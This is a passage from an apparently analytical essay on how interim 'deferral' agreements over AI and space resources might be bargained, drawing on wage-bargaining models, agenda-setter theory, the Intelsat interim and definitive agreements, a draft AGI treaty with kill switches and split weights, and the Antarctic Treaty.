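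But higher costs may not shorten the delay. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a dispute lasts just as long even if it becomes 100 times as costly. The wage that the union will accept falls faster in a costlier dispute, so the firm's gain from holding out rises in proportion to its losses. This result requires the cost of a dispute to be proportional to the value of the workforce, so it doesn't cover a fixed fee. But a fee would let a rich party buy time that a poor one can't afford. A party that expects its holdings to outgrow everyone else's would also gladly pay for an extension, even if it didn't want the time for reflection.

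Patterns across many negotiations can reveal more than a single case. Gu and Kuhn (1998), in *A Theory of Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, suggest that unions prolong talks to find out what other unions in their industry obtain. If so, talks should last longer when more pairs are negotiating at once, and they should end in clusters as the news spreads. A party to a deferral could name the finding it is waiting for, and observers could check whether it stops asking for time once the finding arrives. This test might work for a question about the physics of space travel. It is less promising for moral questions, because people seldom agree on what would show that one has been answered. Humanity may also face each of the largest moral questions only once, which would leave no pattern across cases to study.

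### Wage holdouts

When an American labour contract expires without a new one, the union can strike, or it can hold out, which means its members keep working under the old terms while talks continue. The employer can't change those terms on its own until talks reach an impasse. A holdout therefore works much like a deferral period, with the old contract as the interim baseline.

Cramton and Tracy collected data on 5,002 negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Holdouts occurred in 47% of them and strikes in 10%. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27. Some lasted far longer, and the mean holdout was about two months.

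*A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (Haller and Holden, 1990) and *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) model a union that chooses between striking and working in each period of the talks. Both models have more than one equilibrium, because the wage depends on what the firm expects the union to do. Suppose a worker produces 100, the old wage is 40, and a strike leaves both sides with nothing. If the firm expects the union to keep working after every refusal, the firm loses nothing by refusing a raise, and the wage stays at 40. If the firm expects a strike after every refusal, the two sides split the 100 equally.

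Fernandez and Glazer show that some equilibria involve several periods of strikes before an agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. So a long, wasteful delay doesn't prove that anyone was confused or misinformed.

Cramton and Tracy simplify the problem by having the union choose one threat at the start and keep to it. The wage, when both sides know what the workforce is worth, is then

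the worker's income during the dispute + half of the output that the dispute destroys

Their illustrative figures, with normal output set at 100, are:

| | Worker's income during the dispute | Output lost | Settlement wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 43 (the old wage) | 6 | 46 |
| Strike | 35 (temporary work elsewhere) | 25 | 47.5 |

Workers can reduce output during a holdout by doing only what the old contract requires. If they could not disrupt production, the settlement would be the old wage. Similarly, a party with a poor interim payoff during a deferral has nothing to bargain with except its share of whatever the settlement would add, unless it can make the deferral worse for the others.

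Raising the old wage by 1 raises the settlement after a holdout by 1, because it makes waiting better for the workers and worse for the firm. It has no effect on the settlement after a strike, because nobody receives the old wage during one. The interim baseline therefore determines the result only while the weaker side accepts it. In this model, the union strikes once the old wage falls below about 44, given these figures and the amount of uncertainty that best fits the data.

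Other studies that Cramton and Tracy review support this prediction. Strikes were more common when inflation had eroded the old wage and when local job growth made it easier for strikers to find other work. Similarly, a group whose interim payoff shrinks during a long deferral might turn from patient negotiation to disruption, even if nobody has broken the interim rules.

Firms have a related reason to keep the old wage low. Cramton and Tracy note that a lump sum can give workers the same total pay as a raise without improving their position in the next round of bargaining. For the same reason, a leading AI company might prefer to give the public occasional cash payments instead of a permanent share of its income.

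Unions and firms know they will soon negotiate again, and their stakes are small compared with control of the world's AI. The data also can't show how long an old contract would survive if one side became much stronger each year.

### Vetoes and the right to propose

If every party must agree to a settlement, any one of them can keep the interim baseline in force by refusing. In the earlier four-party example with frozen rules, the AI company receives 165 units under that baseline. With a veto, it never has to accept less, even if the other three agree on how to use AI and space. If any three parties could decide, the two states and the people without holdings could take all 400 units and leave the company with nothing. The company could also join the two states and exclude the people without holdings. Requiring unanimity prevents both outcomes, but a veto only protects what a party receives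 under the baseline, which is 165 units for the company and zero for the people without holdings.

The right to make proposals can matter as much as the right to refuse them. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget. This official, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes an amount, and the voters accept or reject it by majority vote. If the voters reject it, the budget reverts to an amount fixed by law.

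Suppose a council of governments votes on how much of the asteroid belt to open to settlement, and only the leading space power, which wants to open as much as possible, may make a proposal. The median government would like to open 30%, and dislikes going over that as much as falling short by the same amount. If the interim rules keep the whole belt closed, the median government will accept up to 60%, because 60% is as close to its ideal as zero is. If the interim rules already allow 20%, it will accept only up to 40%. If they allow 30%, the leading power can't get more than that.

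The general formula is 2m − q, where m is the median government's ideal and q is a fallback below it. A complete moratorium on space settlement could therefore lead to more settlement than a partial one. This happens only if the leading power controls the agenda and the median government wants at least some settlement. If other governments could make rival proposals, the council would be more likely to choose 30%.

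Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred to spend less. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that a reform then before Congress, which would have made federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years, might increase those budgets by making the fallback worse.

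Oregon school budgets later provided a test. For many years, if voters rejected a school district's proposed budget, the district fell back to an amount based on its 1916 spending, which was often very low or zero. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

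A final offer also makes fallbacks more valuable than they are in Nash's solution. If party 1 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gains one unit for every unit that party 2's fallback loses, instead of the half unit it would gain in Nash's solution. But Romer and Rosenthal's model has only one vote. If voters could reject a proposal and soon receive a better one, they would have less reason to accept the first.

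### When each decision becomes the next fallback

The parties to a deferral may want to adjust the interim baseline as they go, perhaps by allowing a few more data centres or a trial settlement on the Moon. If each adjustment stays in force until they replace it, they have an endogenous status quo, meaning that their last decision sets the fallback for the next one. Pension laws work this way in most countries.

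The political scientist David Baron studied an early model of this kind in 1996. A legislature votes repeatedly on the size of a single programme, and a randomly chosen member proposes each change. Policy moves over time towards what the median member wants. The initial policy affects the path, but its influence fades.

The result is very different when the members divide money. In a 2004 model by Tasos Kalandrakis, three players divide a new dollar in every period by majority vote. If they reject the proposal, they repeat the previous division. Suppose A received the whole dollar last period. If B proposes next, B can take almost all of the new dollar by offering C a trivial amount, since C would otherwise get nothing. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis found, each period's proposer eventually takes the whole dollar, whatever the first division was.

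Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan reached a more hopeful result in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014). Two parties divide a budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. They spend more on the public good if its funding continues until both agree to change it than if its funding falls to zero each year. Continued funding gives the party out of power some protection. Both parties expect to do better under this rule when they are patient, their views are fairly close and power changes hands often. Power may not change hands often during a deferral if one party's lead keeps growing.

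Battaglini and Palfrey (2011), in *The dynamics of distributive politics*, ran such a game in the laboratory. Committees of three Princeton students divided 60 units in each round. A computer chose the first status quo at random. Each member then proposed a division, the computer picked one proposal, and the committee chose between it and the status quo by majority vote. The winning division determined the members' earnings for that round and became the next status quo. A die roll decided whether another round followed.

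In some sessions, the committees had only four options, one of which was always an equal split, (20, 20, 20). The other three options came in two versions. In the first, each option gave one member 30 and the other two 15 each. In the second, each gave two members 30 each and the third nothing.

| | Options other than an equal split | Committees chose an equal split | An equal split survived the next round |
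|---|---|---|---|
| First version | (30, 15, 15) and its rearrangements | 63% of the time | 94% of the time |
| Second version | (30, 30, 0) and its rearrangements | 8% of the time | 51% of the time |

In the first version, two members always lose if the committee abandons an equal split, so an equal starting point is stable. Unequal starting points also tended to last, although less reliably than the theory predicts. In the second version, two members can gain by excluding the third, and equal starting shares give the third member little protection. An equal interim baseline for AI and space would be similarly fragile if a majority could amend it.

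In other sessions, the committees could divide the 60 units however they liked. With linear payoffs, the theory predicts that one member will take nearly everything in each round. This happened only 26% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, and 10% of the time when the chance was 83%. Between the same two conditions, roughly equal splits rose from 10% to 43% of outcomes.

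Fairness doesn't seem to explain the difference. When there were only four options, members voted 96% of the time for whatever paid them more immediately. Battaglini and Palfrey argue that the subjects disliked fluctuating incomes, so they preferred a steady 20 to an occasional 60. Longer games made this stability more valuable. Only one session used the 83% chance, but the comparison suggests that patience can favour equality if power rotates. It doesn't show that the same holds for a party that expects to stay in charge.

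Deliberation adds another difficulty, because its purpose is to let people change their minds. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models parties whose preferences change over time. A party may reject a measure it likes today for fear of being unable to remove it later. The parties therefore disagree more often than their current preferences would suggest, and very patient ones can reach complete gridlock. An expiry date on each interim measure would weaken this fear, since a party could support a trial settlement on the Moon without giving up its position on permanent ones.

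### Reversion rules at a deadline

An expiry date for the whole deferral could stop a party from stalling forever. Deadlines affect when people settle. In Cramton and Tracy's data, only 12% of contracts that ran to their expiry date had a successor agreed beforehand. Of the negotiations still open, 15% ended on the expiry date and 24% the next day, but within a week the daily rate had fallen to about 2%.

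A deadline also needs a reversion rule, which sets what happens if the parties miss it. The simplest rule is that the interim baseline continues. For example, the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat set a target date for replacing their interim agreement, but the agreement stayed in force after the date passed. This rule leaves the disagreement point unchanged. The parties could instead choose an equal division, or an outcome so bad for everyone that nobody would want to miss the deadline.

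| If the parties miss the deadline | Fallback | Settlement if they split the surplus | If party 1 makes a final offer | If party 2 makes a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interim baseline continues | (50, 10) | (70, 30) | (90, 10) | (50, 50) |
| Each gets an equal but reduced amount | (30, 30) | (50, 50) | (70, 30) | (30, 70) |
| Each gets half of everything | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
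| Both get nothing | (0, 0) | (50, 50) | (100, 0) | (0, 100) |

If the parties split the surplus, they reach the same settlement whether the fallback is a shared disaster or an equal division. But if the fallback is a disaster, whoever can make the last offer before the deadline has enormous power. A fallback that gives each party half of everything removes that power, although it also removes any need to negotiate, so the parties would have to be satisfied with the fallback itself.

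A reversion rule shapes the talks long before it takes effect. Suppose the parties receive (50, 10) for ten years without an agreement, and (30, 30) after that. At a discount rate of about 4%, never agreeing is worth about 37 a year to party 1 and 23 to party 2 when the talks start. If they settle immediately, they get about (57, 43). As the deadline approaches, the terms move towards (50, 50). Waiting therefore worsens party 1's terms, which would have stayed at (70, 30) if the (50, 10) baseline had continued indefinitely.

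All of this assumes that the parties believe the rule will take effect and dislike what it would do. The US Congress tried to create such a rule in 2011. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans a few months to find at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts called the sequester would follow, split equally between defence and other spending. Congress meant the cuts to be unacceptable to both parties.

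The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress postponed the cuts from January to March 2013, still found no replacement, and let them take effect. The cuts reduced spending by about $85 billion in the first year. In December 2013, Congress agreed to make them smaller for the next two years.

The sequester was a weaker threat than it looked when Congress wrote it. In the simplest bargaining model, both parties should have preferred a compromise, but many Republicans preferred the cuts to raising taxes, and many Democrats preferred them to deeper cuts in social programmes, several of which the law exempted from the sequester. Each party could also hope that the other would give way first or that Congress would change the law.

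A deferral agreement that threatened everyone with a permanent ban on advanced AI could fail in the same way. Some parties would welcome the ban, and the leading developers might expect governments to abandon it at the last moment. The parties would need to know how each of them ranked the fallback against likely settlements. They would also need a way to prevent themselves from cancelling the fallback, which might be reckless if it were catastrophic.

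### A debate that ends in the same place

Every settlement so far has depended on what happens if somebody refuses. In *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, Chung and Duggan (2019) describe a kind of deliberation in which the starting point does not affect the outcome.

Two players with opposite preferences take turns proposing a position and an argument for it. Each argument ranks all the positions. A new position replaces the current one if the argument ranks it higher. Once either player has used an argument to support a position, neither can use it to support a position it ranks lower. This prevents the debate from going in circles.

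In Chung and Duggan's example, a couple is choosing a car. The wife prefers the sports car, then the luxury sedan, then the minivan, and the husband has the opposite preferences. Of the three arguments they can use, performance favours the sports car, cost favours the minivan and fuel economy favours the sedan. If both argue as skilfully as possible, they choose the sedan, whichever car they start with.

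The general result comes from listing each argument's top-ranked position in order of one player's preferences. With an odd number of arguments, the debate ends at the middle position in this list. With an even number, the player who moves first may have a slight advantage.

The players don't have to be sincere. In one version of the car debate, the wife first recommends the minivan, which she likes least, to use up the argument from cost so that her husband can't save it for later. He then recommends the sports car, which he likes least. A listener who didn't know them would get both their preferences backwards, so the arguments parties make during a deferral may also be poor evidence of what they want.

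The result depends on several assumptions. There are only two players, with completely opposed preferences. The number of positions is finite, and every argument can compare any two of them consistently. Both players know all the previous moves, and they accept an effective argument even when it hurts them, so neither has a veto. They care only about the position the debate settles on.

Chung and Duggan show that the result also depends on people's strategies. If people follow the same rules but raise positions and arguments in an arbitrary order, any position that some argument ranks first can win. If the rules are looser and people can reuse arguments freely, the group may never settle on anything.

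The assumption that only the debate's conclusion matters to the parties is the hardest to meet during a deferral. A party that collects 50 a year while the debate continues also cares how long it lasts, and the proof does not cover such a party. The parties could come closer to meeting the assumption by placing interim income in a fund that neither could use until the debate ended, and dividing the fund in a way that didn't depend on how long the debate lasted.

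Holdings could still affect the result, because a party with more computing power can look for more arguments. Suppose there are three arguments, one each for giving party 1 a share of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the debate ends at the middle position, 50%. If party 1 uses its data centres to find two more arguments for 70% that both sides accept, the middle position becomes 70%, whatever the interim baseline was. Party 2 might have found equally good arguments for its own side if it had had the computing power to look.

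## Interim agreements with a promised renegotiation

In the models so far, a party that does well under the interim baseline usually does well in the settlement too. The satellite organisation Intelsat is a real-world test of this. The United States dominated it for more than eight years under terms that the members had promised to renegotiate, then accepted new terms that gave it much less power.

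### The 1964 terms

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system of commercial communications satellites, and they signed interim agreements in August 1964. The American signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had authorized two years earlier. COMSAT News (1969) explained that the terms were interim because the technology was developing quickly and it was impossible to foresee everything that would matter. MacAskill gives a similar reason for deferring value questions.

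Bargaining power was another reason. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and MacAskill write that the US wanted an agreement quickly and on favourable terms, and had to commit to renegotiating in return. The Europeans got this commitment partly by negotiating as a bloc. COMSAT would have preferred to deal with each country separately, according to documents published alongside the US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* of February 1964, but the European governments refused.

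Each member's votes matched its share of costs and ownership. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0% for COMSAT, the American member, and 8.4% for Britain, the next largest. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (0.83 × 61). Hadshar and MacAskill give a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but a starting share of 60.1% would have let the American share fall to about 49.9%.

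The US could pass ordinary decisions alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. The European members held 30.5 points, and Canada, Japan and Australia held 8.5, so a united Europe could block the US. But if sixty days passed without a decision on the satellites, budgets, contracts or launches of the first few years, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, and the US could go ahead with only Canada, Japan and Australia. The other members could not pass an important decision without the US, and COMSAT also managed the system from day to day.

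### What would have applied if the talks had failed

Under Article IX of the 1964 agreement, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend definitive arrangements by 1 January 1969. The US then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties had to try to bring the new arrangements into force by 1 January 1970. The agreement therefore required a renegotiation without prescribing its result, and the committee even had to consider keeping the interim terms permanently.

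The fallback was the interim agreement itself, which Article XV kept in force until definitive arrangements replaced it, with no end date and no penalty for delay. If the talks had failed, the US would have kept its majority and COMSAT its job. Any member could leave on three months' notice, but the agreement guaranteed no refund of the member's investment. A European government that left in 1969 would also have had no rocket of its own that could launch a comparable satellite.

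The talks opened in Washington in February 1969. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalled that its first head thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises. The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date.

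| | Interim terms, 1964 | US proposal, 1967 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61%, never less than half | No more than 50% | No more than 40% |
| American veto | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT, at least at first | COMSAT under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate satellite systems | None | Domestic systems | Domestic and regional systems, after a review |

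The middle column comes from an American paper of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, supplemented by internal notes from the following year. Under that proposal, substantive decisions would have needed two thirds of the votes. The US expected to hold more than a third for several years, so it would have given up its majority but kept its veto. A 40% cap alone would not have ended the veto. The definitive agreement ended it by also letting the board act when all but three of its members agreed, however many votes those three held.

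### Why the leader gave ground

The US State Department wrote in 1964 that American bargaining power might be at its peak during the system's early years, while the US had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. American negotiators therefore tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible, according to Hadshar and MacAskill. Once the talks began, delay kept those terms in force, though it is hard to tell how much of the three-year overrun was deliberate.

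Washburn said that COMSAT expected other countries' use of the satellites to grow faster than America's, so the American share would fall in any case. This explanation is incomplete, because shares under the interim terms were fixed and did not depend on use. The US could have kept at least half of the votes indefinitely by refusing a deal. The expected decline in its share of use mattered mainly because other countries might eventually leave and launch their own satellites. That threat was still distant in 1971, because Ariane, the first European rocket that could launch satellites of this kind, didn't fly until 1979.

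The conference's voting rules help explain the rest. The only amendment rule in the 1964 agreements covered the technical half of the deal. It required approval by two thirds of the signatories and a recommendation from the committee, where the US had a veto. A new conference avoided that veto. In Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of internal American papers, officials proposed giving each government one vote and requiring two thirds of the delegations to approve final texts. They expected the other members to resent weighted voting and see it as proof that the US meant to dominate. The US, with a 61% share of Intelsat, thus had one vote among more than sixty at the conference.

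The US could still have refused to sign. But in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, English (1969) drafted an argument that the definitive terms could take effect without every existing member, as long as any member that stayed out received a fair financial settlement. He was writing for the American side, which was presumably concerned about a few reluctant members. In principle, the other members could have used the same argument to go on without the US, although they would have had trouble launching new satellites.

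American officials also had something to trade. Three months before the talks began, Doyle and Miller concluded that a permanent American veto was unobtainable and suggested trading it for something like a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for some years. The final deal contained such a guarantee. Their assessment is better evidence than Washburn's recollections, because he had led the negotiations and had reason to present the outcome as sensible. He admitted that COMSAT's chairman at the time seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

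Votes also don't measure payoffs, so the US may have gained from the settlement even though its voting share fell. It had created Intelsat largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it wanted a single system that everyone would join. An organisation that it controlled completely, but that others resented or left, would have been worth less to it.

The United States also kept leverage that no voting rule covered, because a European satellite system would need an American rocket. Under the definitive terms, countries that wanted a regional satellite system had to submit it to Intelsat for a finding on whether it would do the organisation significant economic harm. The finding was only a recommendation, but Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, told COMSAT's president that the US would guarantee launches only for proposals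 that won two thirds of Intelsat's assembly. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of a proposal doing so if the US objected. Europe became fully independent of this leverage only once it had its own rocket, Ariane.

Some decisions made under the interim terms outlasted them. The American telephone company AT&T had been planning satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The US used its early control of Intelsat to get satellites placed in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969, so the main technical choice was settled before the renegotiation started. Most members probably benefited, but a leader with different interests could have used the interim period to make a choice that suited only itself.

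Intelsat shows that a leader's interim votes need not carry over into the final settlement. Interim power may still have lasting effects, though, and Intelsat is a single case in which the leader expected its lead to shrink and cared about its partners' goodwill.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill used Intelsat as the model for a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval to train AI systems above a set size, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. MacAskill describes the work as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

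The treaty would be interim, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Votes would depend on equity, of which the US would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing a reserved 10%. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would have no votes.

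MacAskill does not specify how the members would adopt the definitive terms. Amendments to the treaty need two thirds of the votes, so presumably the definitive terms would too. According to his summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but this condition is not in the treaty text.

| | Votes | Could block the definitive terms? |
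|---|---|---|
| The US | 52% | Yes, alone |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Only if the condition on founders applies, in which case any four could |
| All other countries together | At most 33% | No |

The last row assumes that those countries buy the whole 23% and can also vote the reserved 10%. Even then, the US and the other founders would have 67%, just enough to outvote everyone else. India and China could both be members and oppose the definitive terms without being able to stop them.

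The US might not need the other founders either. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points, only 78 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be exactly two thirds of them. The same problem could arise before anyone bought the 23%, if votes depended on the equity issued so far. Only the condition on founders would then prevent the US from writing the definitive terms alone, so it matters a great deal whether that condition belongs in the treaty.

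The value of a right to block depends on what happens if no agreement is reached, and MacAskill's draft has no equivalent of Intelsat's Article XV. If the date passed without definitive terms, the interim treaty might continue, which would leave the US with its majority. It might also lapse, which would end the ban on outside training and leave each country to rely on the compute, staff and companies under its control. The US has a far larger share of these than anyone else, so it would have a strong position under either reading, and its veto would allow it to wait for the outcome it preferred.

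The starting date of the five years is also open to dispute. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and if necessary, an expert committee would decide when it had arrived. Appointing the committee isn't on his list of major decisions, so a simple majority, and therefore the US alone, could presumably choose its members. A late declaration would extend the American majority, though not beyond 2045. Five years could also be a long time after AGI. In Davidson's illustration of accelerating growth, the larger party's share rose from 60% to 86% in three years.

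Each government had one vote at the Intelsat conference, including the United States. MacAskill's draft omits this rule, although it would be easy to add. The draft also has no withdrawal clause, and a country that left and trained its own frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members. This would weaken the threat to leave that helped smaller countries in Intelsat.

Competition may matter more than any of these clauses. Lipscy (2017) argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that international institutions change more readily when they face competitors, and Intelsat is one of his several cases. MacAskill wants his project to have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, because that would make it easier to slow down at dangerous moments. If Lipscy is right, the same monopoly would weaken the pressure to renegotiate.

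MacAskill chose the American majority for feasibility, because he thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any treaty. Compared with that, even a weak promise of renegotiation leaves the other countries better off. They might also get better terms than he suggests. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that the US depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The allies' leverage is greatest before the US joins and may shrink if the US builds its own factories, so they would do well to settle the voting rule and the fallback at the outset.

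### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill also proposes physical limits during the interim to stop the US, as leader, from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree, if the technology allows it.

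They reduce the leader's outside option. If they made leaving worth less to the leader than the settlement it could expect by staying, its threat to leave would not be credible. They would not reduce the advantage the leader gets from its interim payoff.

The proposal leaves open whether one founder could use the switches alone. If any founder could shut down every data centre by itself, New Zealand, for example, could threaten to do so unless it got better terms, and an accident or a rash decision in any of the nine capitals could halt the project. If all nine had to agree, the US could prevent the others from using the switches against it. A rule that let a smaller number act together would avoid both problems, but the founders would have to agree on that number in advance. The treaty text mentions neither the switches nor the split weights.

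Whoever physically controls the hardware may also be able to defeat these safeguards. A government that occupied a data centre might disconnect a switch before anyone pressed it. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but the model has to run to be useful, and whoever operates the machines may find ways to copy it while it is running. Secure hardware could make copying harder.

Neither measure would stop a leader from slowly gaining strength. American companies would probably do much of the project's work, and their engineers would learn enough to build such systems again. The US would also have more chips outside the project than any other member. If it eventually became able to train an equivalent model in a few months, shutting down the first one would be a minor setback, and the switches might no longer protect the other founders even if they still worked.

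### When the leader is getting stronger

Hadshar and MacAskill accept that Intelsat may be a poor guide here. The US was willing to trade later influence for early control because it expected its lead to shrink. They write that the US might be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI were going to grow.

A promise to renegotiate has different effects in the two cases. Suppose the parties could settle now at (70, 30), with interim payoffs of (50, 10), but agree to wait ten years:

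| The leader's advantage | Interim payoffs after ten years | Settlement then |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | (30, 20) | (55, 45) |
| Stays the same | (50, 10) | (70, 30) |
| Grows | (80, 10) | (85, 15) |

Promising to negotiate later is a real concession for a declining leader, but a leader that is getting stronger would gladly make the same promise because it will get better terms when the time comes. The rising leader would resist committing to a result, such as a cap on its votes that takes effect on a fixed date. The weaker parties should therefore be suspicious if a rising power readily agrees to reopen everything in ten years.

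Intelsat's founders could leave more to later negotiation than the founders of an AGI project could. In 1964 the Europeans needed only a guaranteed conference and some general principles, because their bargaining position was improving with time. The allies of a rising power would need to agree on the voting rule, the fallback if renegotiation failed, and perhaps a limit on that power's share before the interim period began.

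### Reauthorisation clauses

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues more broadly for temporary arrangements. He recommends that new global institutions and major laws concerning AGI include reauthorisation clauses, so that they expire after a set period unless renewed, and cites Intelsat as a precedent. The people who write such rules during a rapid transition will make mistakes, and the clause forces their successors to review the rules.

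Intelsat's interim terms continued until the members replaced them, whereas terms under a reauthorisation clause lapse unless the members renew them. This changes who benefits if the members fail to agree. For example, if an AI company had a temporary licence to own the AI systems it created, the company would benefit if the licence continued by default, and those who wanted the systems to have rights would benefit if it expired.

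Expiry doesn't always help the weaker side. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and allowed only five countries to have nuclear weapons. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, and the same five countries still have their weapons. States without nuclear weapons had demanded faster disarmament, but they accepted the unequal terms because most of them would have been less safe if the treaty had collapsed and their neighbours had started building bombs.

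An AGI treaty might have the same problem. If expiry meant an unrestricted race that the US was likely to win, the other members would renew the treaty on almost any terms. A reauthorisation clause would protect them only if it also limited what the US could do after the treaty expired. For example, it could transfer the project's data centres to a body the US didn't control, provided that body could keep them.

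MacAskill wants stability as well as flexibility during a deferral period, but regular expiry dates can also destabilise an arrangement that works. They give anyone who is dissatisfied repeated chances to bring it down, and people who expect it to end soon may prepare for the race that would follow. Reauthorisation therefore suits rules for particular activities, such as licences or tax arrangements, better than it suits the ban on fighting over the final settlement.

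### The Antarctic alternative

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 was meant to keep later events from affecting competing territorial claims. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to do so.

Article IV left all these positions as they were. Joining the treaty did not mean giving up a claim or accepting anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no activity in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A country can therefore build a research station on land another country claims without gaining any right to the land, and the claimant doesn't have to force it out to protect the claim.

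Unlike the Intelsat agreement, the Antarctic Treaty sets no date for a final settlement. It has suspended territorial claims for 65 years, and the countries involved have avoided serious fighting over them. This is a good record for an interim agreement, though fighting in Antarctica would be expensive and victory would bring little immediate reward.

Even there, activity can be useful to a claimant. In 1978, Argentina arranged for a child to be born at its Esperanza base, in the area it claims, and Chile later did the same at one of its bases. Such births cannot support a claim under Article IV, but the two governments evidently thought they might help if the treaty ever ended. Activity also brings influence within the treaty system. A country that joined later can vote in the regular meetings only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station.

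A deferral agreement could copy Article IV for claims that depend on law. It could provide that landing on an asteroid or putting machines on it during the deferral period creates no title, and that a company's profits from AI systems don't strengthen its claim to own those systems. The parties could then explore space and use AI without each step becoming an argument in the final negotiations. The clause would remove much of the reward for reaching an asteroid first, as long as nobody could defend the asteroid by force.

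Compute and capability are different, because they affect what a party can do if it refuses to agree. A clause could provide that no data centre built during the deferral period will count towards its owner's share. But an owner that refused to agree would still have the data centre, its income and whatever military advantage it provided.

Such a clause can still work if the settlement is valuable enough. Suppose the parties measure their holdings so that the total is always 100. They had 60 and 40 when the deferral began, and they have 77 and 23 when they negotiate. The clause requires them to use 60 and 40 as the disagreement point.

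| Value of an agreement | Settlement under the clause | Settlement from actual holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | (70, 50) | (87, 33) |
| 134 | (77, 57) | (94, 40) |
| 200 | (110, 90) | (127, 73) |

If an agreement is worth 200, party 1 would get 17 more by ignoring the clause, but the 110 it gets under the clause is still much better than its actual fallback of 77. It might keep its word to protect its reputation, or because the others would refuse anything else. If an agreement is worth only 120, the clause would leave party 1 with 70, so it would do better to walk away, as it would from any agreement worth less than 134. The parties' own growth can use up the surplus, so a clause that is safe at the start of a long deferral may fail near the end.

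The Antarctic Treaty supports Article IV by banning military bases and weapons tests and by letting the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time. These rules keep research stations from being used to take territory. A compute clause would need similar support, such as inspections of data centres and limits on military uses of AI. Compliance would be much harder to verify than at a polar base, because the same data centre can be used to design both medicines and weapons.

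## Agreeing on shares before deliberation begins

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty requires countries to ignore what they have done on the continent since signing. A party that has grown far stronger than the others may refuse to bargain on those terms. The parties could instead divide future resources or power at the start, while nobody knows who will lead, and each could deliberate later about how to use its own share.

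Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for such deals by comparing them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract, but only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, the US and China might agree to share the resources of space while each fears that the other will end up dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side controls superintelligence, that side no longer has a reason to share.

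### A sure share against a gamble

In Forethought's main example, two powers each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will win a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls back to 1. Both have logarithmic utility. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units has a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. At even odds, the expected utility of the gamble is

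½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

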